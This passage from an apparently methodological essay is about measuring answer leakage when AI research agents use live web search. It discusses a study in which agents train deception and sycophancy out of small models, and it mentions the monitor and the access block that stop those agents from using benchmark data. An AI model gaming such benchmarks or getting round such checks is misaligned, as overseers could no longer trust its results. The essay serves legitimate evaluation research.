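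On these questions, live search can't return the answer because nobody has published it. If an agent still does better with live search than with a frozen snapshot, the snapshot must lack something useful. On published questions, live search offers the same advantage, and it may also return the answer or later work based on it. This gives three equations:

Gap on unpublished questions = lost realism

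Gap on published questions = lost realism + leakage

Leakage = gap on published questions − gap on unpublished questions

Each gap is the score with live search minus the score with frozen search. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 questions of each kind:

| Questions | Solved with live search | Solved with frozen search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| No public answer | 45 | 39 | 6 |

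On published questions, the agent scores 18 points lower with the frozen snapshot. Lost realism accounts for 6 of those points and leakage for the other 12. Without the second set of questions, the designers could not tell how much of the gap, if any, came from leakage.

The 12-point estimate covers only the extra questions that the agent solved because of a leak. If the agent looked up an answer that it would otherwise have worked out from legitimate sources on the live web, that question counts towards lost realism instead.

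The leakage estimate is also imprecise. Suppose that switching from frozen to live search gained correct answers on 22 published questions and lost them on 4, and gained them on 12 unpublished questions and lost them on 6. The 95% margin of error on the leakage estimate would be about 12 points, so the true figure could be close to zero. Halving the margin would take about 400 questions of each kind.

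The subtraction assumes that the two sets of questions are comparable, so that a frozen snapshot costs the agent as much on one as on the other. This could fail in several ways:

- If the unpublished questions are much harder, the agent may fail them with either kind of search. The gap will then be close to zero even if the snapshot lacks a great deal, and the subtraction will overstate leakage.
- If the published questions are older, designers have to reconstruct a literature from years ago, and many of its pages may be gone. For an unpublished question, they can save today's web. The older snapshot will probably lose more, and the subtraction will count the difference as leakage.
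- If designers build only the published set's snapshot from the target papers' reference lists, hindsight selection will raise the frozen score. The gap will shrink, and the subtraction will understate leakage.
- If the model learned the published answers in training, it may solve those questions with either kind of search, which also hides leakage.

Designers can reduce these problems by using published papers that are only a few weeks old, matching the two sets by field and type of question, and building both snapshots the same way. They should also check that an "unpublished" result hasn't already appeared in a talk or a preprint.

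Miao and colleagues cover three of the four parts of this test. In addition to the 51 published results, they gave PACE six research problems, most of them open, and let it use the current public literature. They report no run on those problems with frozen abstracts. Even with that run, the two sets would be hard to compare, because the six problems are scored from 0 to 7 under a different marking scheme and an open problem is usually much harder than a lemma from a finished paper. Theorems from manuscripts that mathematicians haven't yet posted would be a better match for the published results.

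### Literature access in alignment research

Two recent tests of agents on AI research questions gave them the open web, for different reasons.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The ten behaviours included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method and testing it on benchmarks.

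Before the research agents started, four "librarian" agents searched the web and read papers on the problem. The librarians wrote a shared survey with one entry per method, covering its main idea, when it would and wouldn't help, and the settings needed to reproduce it. The research agents could read this survey and add to it at any time. They also ran a new web search before each proposal, which had to cite at least five references.

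Chen and colleagues describe the literature review and the agents' workflow without mentioning a cutoff date, blocked pages or a frozen collection. However, a monitor rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model, and the operating system blocks the agents' access to the data for a final, hidden benchmark.

Open access is reasonable here because there is no target paper. The score depends on how the trained model behaves, so an agent that finds a good published method and applies it has completed the task. But open access also makes the result harder to interpret as evidence of discovery. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95% used a standard family of training methods. The experiment can't show how well the agents would have done before those methods were published.

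Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers could use AI assistants to search for papers, so neither side worked from a restricted library. A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the human methods as "one-shot" because the researchers couldn't revise them after a test. The agents could revise theirs, so their better results don't show that they made better use of the literature.

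Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment with a different part of the setup missing each time. With the full setup, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Without the literature review, they closed 20.7%. Removing internet access caused no detectable loss.

The results suggest that the survey gave the agents nearly everything they could use from the web, which would be encouraging for designers who want to replace live search with a stored collection. However, each result comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues call them only suggestive. A collection of abstracts might also do much worse, because the survey contained detailed recipes that other agents had drawn from the papers. Sycophancy is also a well-studied problem, for which a few good papers may be enough.

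Anthropic has released the software behind these agents, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with more runs. They could also replace the open web with a snapshot from before the main papers on a behaviour came out. This would test whether the agents can find a method that isn't already in the literature, although Claude Opus 4.8 would probably still know those papers from training.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave its agent full web access because the test questions had no public answers. Both questions came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original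 authors then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission. The researchers call this method a shadow evaluation.

Realism was high by the standard used here, since the agent could search for anything a human researcher could find online that week. Its literature review impressed the graders, who found its first hypotheses similar to their own. They still rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and one grader complained that part of the work repeated earlier papers. A better library wouldn't have fixed the problems the researchers described: the agents engaged only shallowly with the literature in their writing and gave up on promising ideas after small, weak experiments.

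The study had no run with a frozen snapshot, so it covers only one part of the four-part test. Designers would learn little from adding such a run for the same two questions. The agent's papers were poor even with the whole web, so it would probably have failed with a snapshot too, and the gap between the two results would have been close to zero however much the snapshot lacked.

Shadow evaluations could still measure leakage without comparing two sets of questions. The persona paper is now public, so if the researchers reran the same model on the same question with live search, the model could find the published result, which it couldn't have learned in training. Across enough questions, the average rise in score from the first run to the second would estimate the benefit of leakage. Other web pages would also have changed between the runs, so the second run should follow soon after publication.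 The main obstacle is getting enough questions, because each one needs an unpublished paper and authors willing to spend days grading the results.
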